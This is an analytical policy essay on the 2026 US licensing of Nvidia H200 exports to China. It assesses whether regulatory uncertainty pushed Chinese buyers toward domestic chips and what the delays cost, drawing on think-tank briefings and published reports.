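People who want to deny China computing power see a delay in exports as a gain. McGuire said at the Council's briefing that Chinese AI developers were several months behind American ones. If he is right, holding back the best available training chip for two or three months could preserve a meaningful part of that lead. In a discussion covered by IT Brief Australia, Will Hurd, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument about first-mover advantage and compared AI to nuclear fission. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, replied that the controls were not working and were confusing industry.

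McGuire also disputes that American companies lose much when Chinese customers don't buy. Rush Doshi, another speaker at the briefing, argued that because chips are scarce, each one sold to China potentially leaves one fewer for an American buyer, and that Nvidia could have earned the same money at home.

This does not apply to the H200s Nvidia already had in stock, since delaying their sale freed no memory or factory time. McGuire and Doshi spoke before the January rule required Nvidia to certify that its exports would not delay American orders.

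McGuire doubts that a company could credibly make that promise when so many parts are in short supply. He thinks a faithful reading of the rule would block most or all exports, while a loose reading would leave the security problems unsolved. His criticism is of the policy's logic, but it also helps explain the buyers' uncertainty. When applicants can't fully meet the written conditions, the outcome depends on how much officials are willing to overlook, which customers can't learn from the regulation. To change this, Washington would have had to write different conditions, not just settle the disputed licence terms sooner.

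He also worries about the precedent. If Washington applied the same 50% formula to Blackwell chips a year later, he estimates that China could buy 2.5 million GB300s and add more than ten times as much computing power in 2027 as its own factories would supply. Trump excluded Blackwell, but a rule that allows chips once they are no longer the newest could eventually cover it.

Opponents of the sales also define dependence differently. McGuire told the briefing that he agreed with Sacks about spreading American technology, but that this should mean American chips in American clouds running American models. An H200 in an Alibaba data centre running a Chinese model does not fit that description, and might help a rival to the American system. Doshi compared the sales to exporting enriched uranium so that the nuclear revolution would run on American fuel. By this standard, the buyers' hesitation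 did not damage American influence, because the sales would not have increased it.

### Does substitution continue whatever Washington does?

Jessica Brandt, a Council fellow who spoke at the briefing, argued that neither selling nor renting chips to China would stop it from developing its own. She said Beijing had committed itself to doing so long ago, for strategic rather than economic reasons. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written about the H20, argues that the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's self-reliance drive, and that Washington probably could not return to the earlier arrangement by selling chips again.

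If that is right, critics can't blame the hesitation of early 2026 for a campaign that was already years old. Beijing's commitment sets the direction, but the pace depends partly on companies such as ByteDance, which have to decide which chips to build around and how many engineers to assign to the conversion. Those companies wanted Nvidia's chips and Beijing had to restrain them, so reliable American supply could well have slowed the switch away from them, though it could not have stopped it.

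### What the difficulty of checking implies

The State Department had a reason to insist on tough terms before any chips shipped. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that verifying who uses the chips and for what is "nearly impossible" once they are in China. IAPS adds that even if an American seller could guarantee that a Chinese cloud company screened its customers, the seller would have no practical way to monitor what those customers did with the chips.

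Washington has most of its bargaining power before delivery, so a few months of negotiation seems sensible. But stricter wording doesn't necessarily make the chips safer, since Commerce, as McGuire points out, has few ways to prove that a company knowingly made a false certification. That difficulty is a better argument for selling fewer chips, or none, than for spending longer on the know-your-customer clause.

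Brandt suggested renting computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips. The provider could cut off access at any time, customers would find it harder to redirect the computing power unnoticed, and each renewal would be a new chance to bargain. American companies would earn money from the cloud service as well as from the chips. Her proposal serves all three aims at least partly, but its main attraction for Washington is that someone in America can turn off the computing power, which is what Chinese commentators fear about the H200. American policy later moved the other way, with the November rule on data centres abroad.

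### Did buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Chinese companies used more domestic technology in 2026, but this supports the claim only if unsettled American terms made them use more of it than they would have anyway. According to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already fallen to zero by October 2025, so the order hold could delay Nvidia's return but not reduce its share further.

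Wang and Delach write that while Nvidia waited for clarity in early 2026, Alibaba "forged ahead" with the Zhenwu 810E, a high-end chip for both training and inference. This timing doesn't show that the licensing delay prompted Alibaba to develop the chip. Designing an advanced processor and getting it manufactured normally takes years, so Alibaba must have started long before Trump approved the H200. The delay may have affected how many Zhenwu chips Alibaba decided to install, but nobody has published evidence on that.

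DeepSeek is another company that might have switched. Its researchers tested Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip at the time, and found that it performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to McGuire. The gap with the H200 should be at least as wide. DeepSeek then sought permission to buy H200s, which Beijing granted conditionally. The request suggests that DeepSeek doesn't regard Huawei's chips as a full replacement, though it may still use them for inference.

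Limited Chinese chip production also restricted how far buyers could switch to domestic chips. By McGuire's figures, Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s in 2026, while Chinese companies had asked Nvidia for two million. He told the Council's briefing that Huawei's published plans showed its 2026 chip performing worse than its 2025 chip, with nothing as capable as the H200 available until 2028.

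A chipmaker that already sells everything it makes cannot serve another customer straight away, so an extra order from a company that has given up on the H200 lengthens the queue or raises the price without adding any chips to data centres that year. Chinese chipmakers benefit later, when a fuller order book helps them to borrow, expand and persuade software developers to support their products. Beijing was already considering as much as $70 billion in incentives for the industry in December 2025, so a few months of American indecision may have given it little extra help.

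The largest buyers found substitutes for the H200, but many of these also came from Nvidia. In October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which probably need no licence. In November Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve capacity on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to *Empresas chinesas buscam chips da Nvidia no exterior* (2026), Jornal 24 Horas' summary of a Reuters report. A large Chinese cloud provider had discussed reservations internally, and smaller laboratories were looking at rental companies in South-East Asia.

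The claim that uncertainty pushed buyers to Chinese chips is at best partly right. It may be true of smaller companies, as MERICS suggests, but the biggest ones kept looking for ways to use Nvidia's hardware. That helps the goal of keeping Chinese companies dependent on US technology but undermines the goal of denying them advanced chips.

### What uncertainty cost beyond the restrictions

A company that can't buy a chip is worse off whether the law forbids the sale or officials haven't made up their minds. To isolate the harm done by uncertainty, one has to compare what happened with a case in which the rules were just as strict but clear from the start:

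cost of uncertainty = sales under equally strict, settled terms − actual sales

Nvidia sold some H200s to China under the uncertain policy and would have sold none under a settled ban. The claim that uncertainty reduced its sales therefore makes sense only if the alternative is a promptly issued licence with the same conditions.

If Washington's terms had been ready in January, Chinese buyers might have received their H200s before Beijing's attitude hardened. Beijing gave preliminary approval for more than 400,000 of the chips that month but was discouraging purchases by May. Nvidia had enough in stock to supply the buyers.

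If all 400,000 H200s had arrived, Nvidia would have sold about 311,000 more than the roughly 89,000 it sold in its October quarter. At $27,000 each, those additional chips would have been worth $8.4 billion. This is close to an upper limit. Beijing was still writing its conditions in January, and when it admitted H200s in August, it allowed ByteDance and Tencent only about 10,000 each. If it had been as cautious in the spring, faster American licensing would have brought the first small deliveries forward but added little to the total.

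Those 311,000 chips would also have given China more than three-quarters as much computing power as McGuire expected Chinese factories to supply that year. If the $8.4 billion counts as a cost of American indecision, keeping that computing power out of China has to count as a benefit, at least under the denial aim. Comparing the two requires deciding how much the United States should pay to keep an H200 out of China, and no administration document gives a figure.

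Unsettled US terms explain much less of the delay after the spring. US approval records through May carry the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Washington had approved those chips, but most of the H200s among them still had not reached the mainland by November.

Buyers' fear of another reversal lasted longer than the wait for particular terms. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* described the H200 approval as the latest "pendulum swing" in the administration's policy, five months after it had let the H20 back into China. A buyer who expects another reversal will treat the H200 as a temporary purchase and keep its software ready for other chips, which weakens the lock-in that ITIF and Sacks were counting on. This fear probably did more than the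 wait to undermine the aim of keeping China dependent on US chips. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the earlier bans, since buyers fear a cut-off largely because Washington has imposed one before.

Research on older export controls suggests that their effects spread beyond the named companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and a colleague, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. The report found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business by moving their supply chains home or to friendly countries. Their shares underperformed, erasing about $130 billion of market value in total, and their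 bank borrowing, profits and employment fell.

Fear that the restrictions would widen could explain why companies broke with customers outside the controls, but so could a desire to avoid legal risk or political embarrassment. However, the study measures the effect of imposing controls and does not compare clear rules with unclear ones. Nvidia was also an unusual supplier in 2026 because it could sell nearly everything it made, while most companies that lose a large customer can't find another so easily.

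Uncertainty does not always reduce sales, either. In February, Chinese companies held back because an H200 order might commit them to terms they hadn't seen. In November, they rushed to reserve Nvidia computing power abroad because they could still get it and feared that the scandal around Huang would lead Washington to tighten the rules. They were right about the risk, as Commerce released its restrictions on foreign data centres four days after the rush was reported.
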